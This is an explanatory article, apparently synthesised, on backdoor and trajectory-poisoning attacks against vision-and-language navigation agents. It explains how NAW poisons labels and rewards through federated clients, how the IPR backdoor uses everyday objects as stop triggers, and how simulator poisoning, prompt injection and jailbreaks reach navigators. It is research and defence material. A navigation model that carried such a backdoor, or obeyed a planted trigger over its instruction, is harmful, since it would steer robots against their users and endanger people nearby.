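# Backdoor and trajectory-poisoning attacks on navigation agents that follow spoken or written instructions

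## The navigation task and what counts as a backdoor

Vision-and-language navigation (VLN) is the task of using camera views to move through a building to the place a natural-language instruction describes. Researchers in computer vision, language processing and robotics study it as a step towards machines that people can direct in ordinary speech. The agent is a neural network, and in most studies it moves through a simulator built from photographs of real buildings. It learns from recorded routes paired with instructions. Someone who poisons this training data, meaning they alter part of it, can plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a certain pattern, object or phrase.

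### One step of a route

*Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) set up the task in its present form. One of its instructions tells the agent to go upstairs, past a piano and through an archway, turn right at the end of the hallway, and wait by some moose antlers on the wall. The agent starts at a viewpoint, a place where it can stand, and receives a set of images, called views, from there. Some views face neighbouring viewpoints, which the agent can move to. Suppose the viewpoint at the top of the stairs has three neighbours, one through the archway, one in a bedroom and one back down the stairs. The agent then has four options, because it can also stop. It computes a probability for each option from the instruction, the current views and its record of earlier steps, and in a test it takes the most probable one. If it chooses the archway, it moves to a new viewpoint,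 receives new views and chooses again, continuing until it selects stop.

How an agent compares its options affects how a visual trigger can influence it. The 2017 agent chose among six simple commands (left, right, up, down, forward, stop), while later designs score the open directions. *Room-Across-Room* (Ku, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) trained an agent that represents each open direction as a vector of image features and multiplies that vector with its internal state, which carries the instruction and the route so far. The larger the product, the more probable the move. Changing the image in one direction therefore changes the score for moving that way, so a marker pasted into a view can directly attract the agent.

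Researchers deliberately made stopping an action like any other. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presents the recommendations of a working group on navigation research, the first of which is that the agent must signal that it has finished. Otherwise an agent that merely wanders past the goal would count as successful. An attacker can use this rule because the agent is evaluated wherever it stops, so one wrong stop early on settles the outcome of the whole route.

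### R2R, RxR and the buildings an agent has never entered

Anderson, Wu and colleagues published the Room-to-Room (R2R) dataset with the task. They built a simulator from Matterport3D, a collection of 10,800 panoramic photographs of 90 buildings. Viewpoints are about 2.25 metres apart, and each has roughly four neighbours. They sampled 7,189 paths, each the shortest route between two places, mostly in different rooms. A path takes four to six moves and covers about ten metres. More than 400 crowd workers wrote 21,567 instructions, three for each path, with an average length of 29 words.

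The buildings fall into three groups: 61 for training, 11 for validation and 18 for the final test. The researchers also held back 1,020 instructions from the training buildings to compare how an agent does in buildings it knows ("seen") and buildings it has never entered ("unseen"). The better of the original agents reached the goal on 38.6% of seen routes and 21.8% of unseen ones, while people managed 86.4% in the test buildings. The agent scores are now out of date, but the split is still needed because an agent can learn what particular houses look like instead of what the words mean. The split matters for backdoors too, because a trigger that works only in the rooms where the attacker trained it is a much smaller threat than one that works in unseen buildings.

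Room-across-Room (RxR) is larger, with 16,522 paths and 126,069 instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu. Annotators spoke their directions while moving through the virtual building and then transcribed the recordings, so even "spoken" instructions reach the agent as text. The instructions average 78 words. Ku and colleagues wanted to remove patterns in the paths that an agent could exploit while ignoring the instructions. Every R2R path is a shortest path of similar length, whereas RxR paths vary widely around an average of 14.9 metres, and 44.5% are not the shortest way to the goal. A program that receives the correct first move and then walks straight ahead for the average number of steps succeeds on 27.2% of unseen R2R routes and 13.7% of RxR ones. People succeed on 93.9% of RxR paths.

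One of their experiments measured how much their multilingual agent relied on the instruction. The agent succeeded on 22 to 23% of unseen RxR routes. When trained and tested without images, it still succeeded on 16 to 18%. Without the instruction, it fell to 7.8%, slightly below a random walk at 8.8%. For that agent at least, nearly all navigational skill depended on the language, so a trigger that overrides the language overrides nearly everything the agent has learned.

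In both datasets the agent jumps between fixed viewpoints. Anderson, Chang and colleagues had already recommended continuous movement, because real robots do not travel on a graph, and Ku and colleagues suggested that RxR could move to a continuous simulator by Krantz and others. In *BadNAVer*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe how agents developed from NavGPT, in which GPT-4 chose moves from written descriptions of the views, to navigators that give the images directly to a multimodal language model and need no navigation training. Language-model navigators are more flexible, but the early ones navigated poorly. In *PINA*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) found that NavGPT earned less than half of the available score on indoor routes even without an attack.

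The agents in the backdoor studies are older. *Navigation as Attackers Wish?* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the Navigation as Wish attack (NAW), used two designs, Envdrop from 2019 and CLIP-ViL from 2022. Both move on the viewpoint graph and rely on LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that language models mostly no longer use. The results are good evidence about agents of that kind, but they don't show whether a navigator built on a large language model would learn a backdoor as easily, from as little poisoned data.

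### What the agent learns from

VLN agents learn in two ways, and each gives an attacker something to alter.

In imitation learning the training data name a teacher action at every step: the correct next move on the recorded route. The agent assigns a probability $p_t(a^*_t)$ to that action, and training reduces the loss

$$L_t = -\log p_t(a^*_t).$$

If the agent at the top of the stairs gives the archway a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39; at 0.9 it is 0.11. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this loss, which makes the archway more probable the next time the agent encounters a similar view and a similar phrase together. The loss doesn't depend on whether the archway is the correct choice, so if the label were the bedroom instead, training would teach the agent to enter the bedroom just as efficiently.

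A program can also compute the labels during training, instead of reading them from a stored file. Anderson, Wu and colleagues compared "teacher-forcing", in which the agent stays on the recorded route during training, with "student-forcing", in which it follows its own guesses and a program finds the shortest way to the goal from wherever it ends up. Student-forcing worked better (their 38.6% comes from it) because it shows the agent how to recover from mistakes. It also lets whoever controls the program choose the labels at places no recorded route visits.

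In reinforcement learning, the agent tries a move without being told the correct one, receives a number (the reward), and shifts towards moves that bring higher rewards. *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping* (Ilharco, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical scheme in which the reward at each step is the number of metres the agent has moved closer to the goal, with a final reward of +1 for success or −1 for failure. The agents that Zhang and colleagues attacked learn from both labelled correct moves and rewards. If an attacker changed only the labels, the rewards would still train the agent to move towards the true goal, so a thorough attack has to deal with both.

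### Three scores for a route

Success rate (SR) is the share of test routes on which the agent stops within three metres of the goal, measured along walkable paths and not through walls. If $S_i$ is 1 for a success on route $i$ and 0 for a failure, then over $N$ routes

$$SR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i .$$

Success weighted by path length (SPL), the main measure that Anderson, Chang and colleagues recommend, takes marks off for wandering. With $\ell_i$ for the shortest distance from start to goal and $p_i$ for the distance the agent actually covered,

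$$SPL = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right).$$

An agent that always arrives but walks twice as far as necessary has an SR of 1 and an SPL of 0.5.

Neither score looks at where the agent went on the way. Normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW), which Ilharco and colleagues introduced, compares the whole route with the reference route. Dynamic time warping pairs the viewpoints of the two routes in order, first with first and last with last, in whichever way gives the smallest total distance between partners. (A viewpoint may have several partners, so the routes can differ in length.) Call that total $DTW(R,Q)$, for a reference route $R$ with $|R|$ viewpoints and an agent's route $Q$. With the three-metre success threshold as $d_{th}$,

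$$nDTW(R,Q) = \exp\left(-\frac{DTW(R,Q)}{|R|\cdot d_{th}}\right).$$

An identical route scores 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the routes diverge. The formula, averaged over the test routes, is still in use. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) includes it alongside a stricter version that gives no credit unless the agent also reaches the goal.

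A small invented example shows the differences. A corridor has five viewpoints, A to E, spaced two metres apart, and the instruction leads eight metres from A to E. Room X is two metres off B, room Y is two metres off C, and room Z is two metres beyond Y.

| Route taken | Distance walked | SR | SPL | nDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 8 m | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, X, B, C, D, E | 12 m | 1 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
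| A, B, C, Y, Z | 8 m | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Average | | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

For the detour into X, the pairing with the smallest total distance matches X with B, for a total of two metres, which gives $\exp(-2/15)$, or 0.88. For the route that ends in Z, the pairing has to match D with Y (four metres apart on foot) and E with Z (eight metres), which gives $\exp(-12/15)$, or 0.45.

A hijacked agent might take the route to Z. SR and SPL are both zero for that route, while nDTW is still nearly half its maximum because of the stretch before the turn. The detour into X is a more awkward case, because an attacker could make the agent look into a side room and then continue to its goal without changing SR. Anderson, Wu and colleagues chose to judge only the end point because many R2R instructions do not specify a route. That is defensible for ordinary navigation, but it is a weak test of whether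 someone else is steering the agent.

Some evidence suggests that the blind spot matters in practice. Ilharco and colleagues trained one agent on rewards for approaching the goal and another on rewards for nDTW, then tested both on a version of R2R with winding routes. The two succeeded about equally often (28.7% and 28.5%), but the nDTW agent kept closer to the described path (30.4 against 26.9 on a scale of 100). *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) also warns that a high SPL requires strict adherence on short paths but allows large deviations on long ones. This rules out comparing SPL between datasets whose paths differ much in length, such as R2R and RxR.

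### Two conditions and an origin

A backdoored agent must navigate about as well as an agent trained on clean data when no trigger is present. When the trigger is present, it must do what the attacker chose, whatever the instruction says.

Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, give both conditions a mathematical form for reinforcement learning in general. Let $\pi^+$ be the poisoned agent and $\pi$ an agent that the same algorithm produces from clean training. Let $s$ be a situation, $\delta(s)$ the same situation with the trigger added, and $a^+$ the action the attacker wants. For an agent that picks from a fixed list of actions, the attacker tries to make two averages over situations as small as possible:

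$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\,1-\pi^+(a^+\mid \delta(s))\,\right] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_s\left[\,\left|V_{\pi^+}(s)-V_{\pi}(s)\right|\,\right].$$

The left expression is the probability that the agent does not take the attacker's action when the trigger is present. In the right expression, $V$ is an agent's expected total reward on its intended task, so the expression measures how much the poisoned agent's normal performance differs from that of its clean counterpart.

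Applying this to navigation requires two changes. First, the situation $s$ must include the instruction as well as the views, so that the average also runs over instructions. This captures the condition "whatever the instruction says". Second, the attacker's action does not have to be one fixed command. In NAW it is "go to the viewpoint in the marked view", which may mean left in one room and straight on in the next. Both quantities are matters of degree, and no threshold separates a good backdoor from a clumsy one. An average can also be near zero even when individual routes change a good deal.

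Poisoning the training data does not always create a backdoor. Suppose an attacker scrambles a share of the labels, and the agent's success rate falls from 60% to 35% in every building. This is sabotage rather than a backdoor, because there is no trigger and the attacker has not chosen a specific behaviour. An ordinary test would reveal the drop in performance.

An agent that walks to the main bedroom whatever anyone tells it has no backdoor in the sense used here, because it fails on almost every test route and so never navigates normally. This is true even though the attacker chose that behaviour and controls the agent more completely than most backdoors would allow. If the agent goes to the bedroom only in one particular house and follows instructions everywhere else, it does have a backdoor, and the look of that house is the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues require that situations with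 the trigger never overlap with ordinary ones. When they do overlap, because the trigger is a common piece of furniture or the house happens to be in the test set, the planted behaviour affects the clean scores, and meeting one of the two conditions makes it harder to meet the other.

An object designed after training has ended is the hard case for the definition. Yang and others (2024) took a finished VLN agent and optimised the appearance of a three-dimensional object until the sight of it induced the behaviour they wanted. The agent behaves normally when the object is absent, so judged by behaviour alone, the attack satisfies both conditions. But the attackers did not tamper with the agent. They searched for a weakness that clean training had left in it.

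Behaviour alone therefore cannot identify a backdoor, and the definition needs the word "trained-in". In principle, one can check this by retraining the same design on clean data and showing the new agent the same object. If the response disappears, the original training caused it and it was a backdoor. If the new agent responds the same way, the weakness comes from the design or the clean data. The distinction matters in practice because a defender might find a backdoor by inspecting training data or model updates, but neither contains any trace of an object that someone invents after training.

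### Attacks that need no access to training

Yang's object is a test-time adversarial attack, which alters what the model perceives without changing the model. Wang, Hu and Mu (2025), in *Safety of Embodied Navigation*, write the altered view as $V' = V + \delta$, where $\delta$ is a small change to the original image that people usually cannot detect but that makes the agent choose a different move. A backdoor trigger need not be subtle or finely tuned, because the attacker has already trained the agent to respond to it. In NAW, the trigger is a patch of random noise. The same survey divides attacks into physical ones, which change the surroundings, and model-based ones, which target the model. Yang's object is a physical attack and NAW is a model-based one, but both use something visible in a room, so backdoors are better distinguished by when the attacker intervened than by where.

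Prompt injection adds attacker-written text to an agent's input. Liu and colleagues' attack, PINA, does this to navigators that run on language models, with wording refined by trial and error on a stand-in system. It succeeded in 75% of cases against an indoor agent and in all cases against an outdoor one. An attack counted as successful if the agent failed its mission, which is easier than steering it to a place the attacker chose, so these rates are not directly comparable with those of a backdoor that dictates the agent's next move.

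A jailbreak also uses language, but it targets the model's refusal to do harm. A jailbroken navigator does harm by following its instruction, whereas a backdoored one does harm by disregarding it. Lyu and colleagues gave navigators malicious instructions, such as running at a crawling baby, in three forms: plain, after a prefix meant to switch off safety rules, or added to the end of a harmless route. They report an average success rate above 90%, with wide variation between models and methods. On one open model, Qwen2.5-VL, the plain instruction worked in 85.5% of attempts and the version with a jailbreak prefix in only 54.3%, which suggests that the model had little protection against such instructions to begin with.

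*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers and sorts attacks by the part of the system they affect. It lists backdoors under perception, under planning, and under action and interaction. An agent that walks towards a marker fits best under planning, because training has changed the move it selects, and it need not mistake the marker for anything else.

### Who could plant a backdoor

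Four kinds of people come into question, and they differ in what they can touch.

People who contribute data can alter only the parts of a dataset that come from contributors. In R2R, crowd workers wrote the instructions but an algorithm drew the paths, so no worker could change a teacher action, although someone who edited and redistributed the finished dataset could. In RxR, annotators also supplied paths. A second group, the Followers, listened to each instruction and walked the route themselves, and Ku and colleagues use those walks as extra training paths, which improved their agents on most measures. The quality check tests whether the Follower ended within three metres of the goal. It is sensible for its purpose, catching bad instructions, but it would pass a walk that reached the goal by a strange detour. An annotator still could not add a marker to the photographs, so a visual backdoor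 would have to use something already in the building.

In federated learning, each data holder trains on its own machine and sends the server only model updates, which gives a malicious participant more freedom. Zhang and colleagues study this setting, with each house as a client. The attacker controls some of the clients, including their images, labels and rewards, and can send the server any update. The attacker does not control the other clients, whose honest updates dilute the poisoned ones.

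Publishers of model weights have the most power, because they run the entire training process and release only the result. Rathbun and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for assuming that the adversary has this much control, which they call unrealistic. The assumption is unrealistic for an outsider, who would have to break into someone else's machine, but not for a publisher. The publisher's position is not rare, because navigation agents have always used other people's weights. The 2017 agent took its image features from a network that others had trained to classify photographs, CLIP-ViL builds on OpenAI's CLIP, and the open models that Lyu and colleagues tested are general-purpose releases that were not designed mainly for navigation. Poisoning a component gives an attacker less power than poisoning a whole navigator, though, because the backdoor has to survive any further training and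 the attacker may not know that anyone will use the component for navigation.

The supplier of the simulator sees neither the instructions nor, in many set-ups, the rewards, but Rathbun and colleagues show that it can still plant a backdoor. Their attack, Daze, occasionally inserts a trigger into what the agent observes. If the agent then takes any action other than the attacker's, the simulator executes random actions in place of the agent's for several steps, which worsens the agent's results. If the agent takes the attacker's action, the simulator carries out a sensible move instead, so complying doesn't hurt its results. The agent therefore learns to comply from rewards the attacker hasn't altered. The backdoor also carried over to hardware. A small wheeled robot had learned to cross a junction safely, but it accelerated into another robot when the trigger appeared.

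Daze is an attack on reinforcement learning that was tested on robot control and Atari games, which involve no instructions. VLN agents also learn by imitation, which random execution of their moves does not corrupt in the same way. But the Matterport3D simulator supplies both the images and the list of viewpoints the agent can reach, so a malicious version of it could manipulate more than Daze does. An attack on VLN training through the simulator looks possible, but Daze does not demonstrate one.

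## How poisoned routes teach an agent to follow a marker

In NAW, Zhang and colleagues train an agent to walk towards any view that contains a certain noise pattern. The attacker doesn't modify the finished agent or the server that assembles it, so the backdoor must reach the agent through ordinary rounds of federated learning.

### A round of training with many houses

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed federated learning for mobile phones. Phones hold a lot of data that would improve a model, but much of it is private, so only model updates leave the phone.

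Zhou and Wang (2022), in *FedVLN*, applied the idea to navigation, where the private data are pictures of someone's home and a record of what people there told the agent to do. Each building is a client. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a fifth of the clients at random and sends them the current weights, $w^{t-1}$. Each chosen client trains its copy for a few passes over its own routes, ends up with weights $w_i^t$, and returns the difference $\Delta w_i^t = w_i^t - w^{t-1}$. The server then takes a weighted average of the differences and moves the shared model in that direction:

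$$w^t = w^{t-1} + \eta \sum_{i \in \phi_t} \frac{n_i}{\sum_{j \in \phi_t} n_j}\,\Delta w_i^t .$$

Here $\phi_t$ is the set of chosen clients and $n_i$ is the number of training examples at client $i$, so a house with more routes gets more weight. The server's learning rate, $\eta$, sets how far the model moves. Each round uses a new selection of houses, and training continues until the model stops improving.

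Agents trained this way navigate about as well as agents trained on all the data in one place. In unseen R2R buildings, Zhou and Wang's EnvDrop agent succeeded on 47.5% of routes after federated training and 44.5% after centralized training. Their CLIP-ViL agent succeeded on 53.4% and 53.6%, respectively. In the buildings they had trained in, federated agents did worse by an average of 2.8 percentage points.

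The scheme's privacy also protects an attacker, because the server receives no images, instructions or labels and so can't check whether a label names the correct door. It could look for unusual updates instead, but honest updates already vary a lot, and an unusual one may simply come from an unusual house. In *pFedNavi*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found large differences among the houses in RxR in number of rooms, number of viewpoints, instruction length and variation in route length.

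Federated navigation is still a research setting, and Yang and colleagues simulated all their clients on a single computer. Their method keeps some of the network's layers private to each house and shares the rest. They tested no attacks, so it is unknown whether a backdoor would spread as easily between these partly private agents.

### What a malicious client changes

Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the data on the malicious clients, the updates those clients send, the training settings and the loss function, but not the details of the model. They call this a black-box setting and argue that people who only supply houses don't need to know how the model works. A real attacker may know more, because each client trains a full copy of the agent and someone who controls the client's computer could probably read the weights.

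In NAW, the malicious client trains its copy of the model in the normal way, but on altered data, and sends the result to the server. The attacker could send arbitrary updates instead, but NAW does not do this.

The marker is an image of random noise, the same size as a view, that stays the same throughout training. At each step of a training route, with probability $p = 0.3$, the client adds the noise to one view by summing the pixel values of the two images, so the noise covers the whole view. Zhang and colleagues draw the marker as a red flag in their illustrations, but no flag appears in the data. At each marked step, the client also replaces the teacher action with the viewpoint in the marked view, regardless of where the instruction leads.

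The malicious client leaves the images and imitation labels unchanged at the remaining 70% of steps. A route with six decisions will have about two marked steps on average, and nearly nine in ten such routes will have at least one. The agent therefore learns both to navigate normally and to follow the marker, often from the same route.

### One poisoned step

The imitation loss on a malicious client is

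$$L_{IL} = \sum_t \left[-B_t \log p_t(a^*_t) - (1-B_t)\log p_t(a'_t)\right], \qquad B_t \sim \mathrm{Ber}(1-p),$$

where $a^*_t$ is the teacher action and $a'_t$ is the move to the marked view. $B_t$ acts as a switch. It is the result of a weighted coin toss, which gives 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. When it is 1, the right-hand term vanishes and what remains is the ordinary imitation loss. When it is 0, the teacher action drops out and only the probability of the marked view counts.

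Suppose the agent is at the top of the stairs again, with an instruction that leads through the archway, and the noise covers the view of the bedroom door. The agent gives the archway a probability of 0.7, the bedroom 0.1, and the other two options a combined 0.2. The loss is $-\log 0.7$, or 0.36, with the true label and $-\log 0.1$, or 2.30, with the poisoned label.

These agents score each option and convert the scores to probabilities with a function called softmax. Each training step pushes the labeled option's score up with a strength of 1 minus its probability, and pushes every other option's score down with a strength equal to that option's probability.

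| Option | Probability | Push with the true label | Push with the poisoned label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archway (correct) | 0.7 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| Bedroom (marked) | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| The other two together | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The true label pushes the correct door up only gently, because the agent was already mostly right. The poisoned label pushes the marked door up three times as hard, mostly at the expense of the correct door. This push weakens as the agent learns. Once the agent gives the marked door a probability of 0.9, the upward push is only 0.1, so the push is strongest on the marked steps where the agent still follows the instruction.

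In NAW, the noise is present exactly when the label changes. An agent that uses the noise to tell the two cases apart can bring the loss close to zero in both, so training favours it over an agent that hedges between the two labels. If the labels changed without any visible sign, training would instead produce an agent that is wrong 30% of the time. Such an agent would see the same room and the same instruction repeatedly, with the archway as the label 70% of the time and the bedroom 30% of the time. The best it could do is assign probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, for an average loss of 0.61.

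EnvDrop scores open directions much as Ku and colleagues' agent does, which also makes this easy to learn. Tan, Yu and Bansal (2019), in *Learning to Navigate Unseen Environments*, write the score of direction $k$ as

$$g_k^{\top} W_G\, \tilde{h}_t ,$$

where $g_k$ holds the direction's image features and angles, $\tilde{h}_t$ is the agent's internal state and $W_G$ is a matrix that the agent learns. Adding noise to the image changes $g_k$ to $g_k + d$, which adds $d^{\top} W_G\, \tilde{h}_t$ to the score. If the noise shifts the features of different photographs in roughly the same direction, one adjustment to the weights can make this extra term large for any marked door in any building. This is a simplification, because the image network is not linear and $d$ varies from photograph to photograph. The noise also reaches $\tilde{h}_t$, since the agent's state includes a summary of all the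 views around it. Still, it gives a plausible reason why the attacker does not have to train the response separately for every kind of room.

### Two versions of the altered reward

Unaltered rewards would conflict with the poisoned labels. In Tan and colleagues' scheme, the agent walks a second route, sampling its own moves. At each step, its reward is the number of metres it gains towards the goal. When it stops, it receives +3 if it is within three metres of the goal and −3 otherwise.

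NAW therefore changes the reward at marked steps to +1 if the agent chooses the marked view and −1 if it chooses anything else. Zhang and colleagues also set the reward for stopping to 0 wherever the agent stops, so the rewards on a malicious client no longer train it to stop at the goal. The agent has to learn that from the unaltered imitation labels and from the honest clients.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix follows a different rule. At a marked step, it always moves the agent through the marked door, whatever the agent chose, then gives −1 if the move brought the agent closer to the goal and +1 otherwise. The two rules agree when the marker is on a door that leads away from the goal, but conflict when it is on the correct door. In the table below, the correct door brings the agent two metres closer to the goal and the wrong door takes it two metres further away.

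| Marked step | Normal reward | Main text | Pseudocode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker on the wrong door, agent enters it | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| Marker on the wrong door, agent enters the correct one | +2 | −1 | Cannot happen |
| Marker on the correct door, agent enters it | +2 | +1 | −1 |

In the last case, the pseudocode's imitation label teaches the agent to enter the marked door, but its reward discourages this. Zhang and colleagues do not say which rule produced their results. The main-text rule fits the attack more naturally, because they measure its success by how often the agent picks the marked view. Both versions use the same imitation label, so the central mechanism does not change, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose one of the two rules.

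### Why the instruction loses its influence

At an ordinary step, the label depends on the instruction. If one instruction leads from the top of the stairs through the archway and another leads into the bedroom, the views are identical but the labels differ, so the agent can reduce its loss only by using the language. At a marked step, both instructions have the same label, which is whichever view contains the noise. The agent can therefore predict the label from the marker's position without using the instruction.

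In these agents the words have their effect through attention, a mechanism that gives each word a weight according to its relevance at the current step. In EnvDrop the weight of word $j$ is

$$\beta_{t,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(u_j^{\top} W_U\, h_t\right),$$

where $u_j$ represents the word, $h_t$ is the agent's state after taking in the views, and $W_U$ is another learned matrix. The agent adds up the word vectors in proportion to these weights and combines the sum with $h_t$ to form the state $\tilde{h}_t$ that it uses to score the doors. At an ordinary step, placing more weight on "through the archway" makes the archway more probable, so the loss falls and training strengthens the connection between the phrase and the sight of the arch. At a marked step no phrase predicts the label. Training has no consistent reason to favour one phrase over another, and it does have a reason to make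 the choice of door depend less on all of them.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the backdoor breaks the link between language and vision and leaves the attention weights "chaotic". They illustrate this with a drawing of an agent beside a corridor. In the drawing, the words about walking along the corridor have high weights in the clean agent, while the attacked agent's weights are scattered. These weights are illustrative and were not measured in a trained agent.

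The indirect evidence that poisoning disorders attention is mixed. In one round of training, the malicious client's attention-layer parameters did not stand out from those of the other eleven clients. Each client also trained small extra vectors placed just before the attention layer, and the malicious client's vectors did stand out. This second comparison is the basis of the proposed defence, Prompt-Based Aggregation (PBA). Poisoned training evidently leaves some trace near the point where the agent combines words and views, but this does not establish that attention itself becomes disordered. The agent could also attend to the right phrase as usual and still choose the marked door, because the marker contributes more to the score than the whole phrase does. The route would be the same whether or not attention was disordered, but inspecting attention weights would reveal the backdoor only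 if it was.

The instruction loses influence only at marked steps. The agent must still use it at most steps on a malicious client and at all steps on an honest one, and its clean performance stayed close to that of an unattacked agent. The attacked agent learns to follow the instruction unless the noise is present.

### Five houses out of sixty-one

Zhang and colleagues made each of the 61 training buildings a client and put five of them under the attacker's control. In each round, the server chose 12 clients, and each trained for five passes over its own data. The server's learning rate was 2. On average, one of the 12 clients was malicious. If the server chose at random, about a third of rounds included no malicious client and about a quarter included two or more.

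Within a malicious client, about 30% of training steps carry the marker. Across all 61 clients, the poisoning rate is about 2.5%, assuming that every building supplies the same amount of data.

A simplified calculation shows how so small a share can have a large effect. Let $m$ be the strength of the shared model's response to the marker, from 0 for none to 1 for complete obedience. Suppose that each round includes one malicious client, which trains its copy to full strength, and that the eleven honest clients leave the response as they found it. With equal amounts of data and a learning rate of 2, the response grows by

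$$m_t - m_{t-1} = 2\cdot\tfrac{1}{12}\,(1-m_{t-1}),$$

so every round closes a sixth of the remaining gap. After ten rounds $m$ is already 0.84. Real networks do not average so neatly, and honest training probably wears the response down somewhat. But the noise pattern never occurs in an honest house, so the honest data contain no examples that teach the agent to ignore it. Averaging dilutes the attacker's contribution in any one round without correcting it.

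To test the backdoor, Zhang and colleagues added the same noise to views on validation routes, this time with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Their attack success rate (ASR) is the share of marked steps at which the agent chose the marked view. They ran the same test on agents trained without malicious clients.

| Dataset and agent | Seen, unattacked | Seen, NAW | Unseen, unattacked | Unseen, NAW |
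|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R, EnvDrop | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| R2R, CLIP-ViL | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| RxR, EnvDrop | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| RxR, CLIP-ViL | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

In unseen buildings, the attacked agents chose the marked view at 66 to 85% of marked steps, while the unattacked agents chose it at only 5 to 9%. The unattacked agents have the same architecture and learned from clean versions of the same routes, so the poisoned training must account for nearly all of the difference.

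The rates in seen and unseen buildings are also close, which matters more for the threat because an attacker who owns five houses gains influence over the agent in houses they have never entered. The similarity is less surprising given that 56 of the 61 "seen" buildings belong to honest clients, where the agent never saw the marker during training. In both columns, then, the response has to carry over from a few houses to many others.

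On R2R, CLIP-ViL navigated better than the other agent and also followed the marker more often, by 17 percentage points in unseen buildings. On RxR, it followed the marker more often by 7 points in unseen buildings and 1 point in seen ones. Two designs are too few to show whether better image features make an agent easier to hijack, and the table gives single figures without error ranges. Zhou and Wang used only RxR's English instructions. Zhang and colleagues, who built on Zhou and Wang's framework, do not say whether they included the Hindi and Telugu instructions, so it is unclear how much of RxR's variety the results cover.

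Every one of these rates describes a single step, and an agent that obeys one marker has not necessarily walked the attacker's route.

### A marker with no place in the room

The marker in NAW is noise that covers one view at a marked step, and it has no position in the building. It disappears when the agent moves on, unless another coin toss places it somewhere new. A real poster beside the bedroom door would look larger from nearby and slanted from the side, would extend into neighbouring views, and might still be visible from the next viewpoint. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a real object in the simulator would have to look right from every viewpoint, and say that their strategy "may not be practical enough" for this reason.

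Tan and colleagues ran into a related problem when designing EnvDrop, which creates new training houses by removing visual features from existing ones. Removing features separately in each view worked badly. A chair missing from one view could still appear in the next, or reappear when the agent moved. Removing the same features from every view in the house worked much better. The experiment involved ordinary navigation, but it shows that consistency between views affects what this agent learns. A backdoor trained on isolated noisy images might respond more weakly to an object that stays in place. It might instead respond more strongly, because the agent would see the object several times.

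An attacker would also need a way to show the marker to a working robot. Adding noise to a camera image requires access to the image before it reaches the agent, and someone with that access could interfere more directly. A printed copy of the pattern would not require this access, but it would hide part of the scene instead of blending with it, and its appearance would change with the lighting. Zhang and colleagues did not test a printed copy.

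Other researchers have since used objects in the scene as triggers. *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, the test-time attack with an optimised three-dimensional object, diverted navigation agents even on instructions and paths not used to design the object, but it needed full access to the agent's weights. In *BEAT* (2025), the attacker fine-tunes a household agent so that seeing an object such as a knife switches it to a different goal for the rest of the task, whereas NAW trains a reaction to a marker at one step. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) optimised the texture, position and size of a rendered object and poisoned only 1% of the training data. In one set of tests, the object led the model to the attacker's target in 86.4% of cases, but that model controls a robot arm and does not have to recognise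 the object from one room to the next.

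## Everyday objects as triggers: a backdoor that makes the agent stop

In place of added noise, He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Everyday Object Meets Vision-and-Language Navigation Agent via Backdoor*, used three ordinary things that were already in the photographed houses as triggers: a yoga ball, a wall painting and a door. Their attack, the IPR Backdoor, trains an agent to stop when it reaches a viewpoint where the chosen object is in sight. The letters stand for imitation learning, pretraining and reinforcement learning, the stages of training that the attack alters. (Pretraining here means preparing the network that turns images into numbers, before the agent learns to navigate.)

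The attacker here publishes model weights and fully controls the training. The attack adds about 20 hours of training on one graphics processor. The backdoored agent has the same structure and number of parameters as a clean one and runs no slower, so users can't detect the backdoor from the agent's size or speed.

### From a pasted picture to a real object

The attacker needs either a photo of an object in the house where the agent will work or an object to place there later, but doesn't otherwise need to know the house. During training, a program pastes a picture of the object at a random position into views of the training houses. The main tests use houses the agent didn't see in training, with nothing pasted in, so the agent sees the real object where it stood when the house was photographed.

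Using an everyday object as the trigger is closer to a physical attack than using the noise in NAW. He et al. show two views of each object that differ in angle and size, and report that their agents recognised the objects despite such changes.

Still, all three objects came from the test houses, so the pasted pictures and the test views probably belong to the same collection of photographs. An attacker's phone picture would differ more from the test views in camera and lighting. The experiments also did not include look-alikes, such as a yoga ball of another colour.

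The result for the door trigger suggests that the backdoor doesn't respond to every similar object. The agent with this trigger succeeded on 65.9% of clean test routes, the same as an agent without a backdoor. Routes through a house pass many doors, so an agent that stopped at all of them would rarely reach its goal. The agent must therefore respond to something particular about that one door. This keeps the backdoor hidden, but an attacker can't count on just any door to set it off.

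### What a stop achieves

A robot has to stop in the right place before it can pick something up or do any other job there, so stopping in the wrong place affects more than the route. He and colleagues give the example of an attacker who halts robots in a factory to disrupt production.

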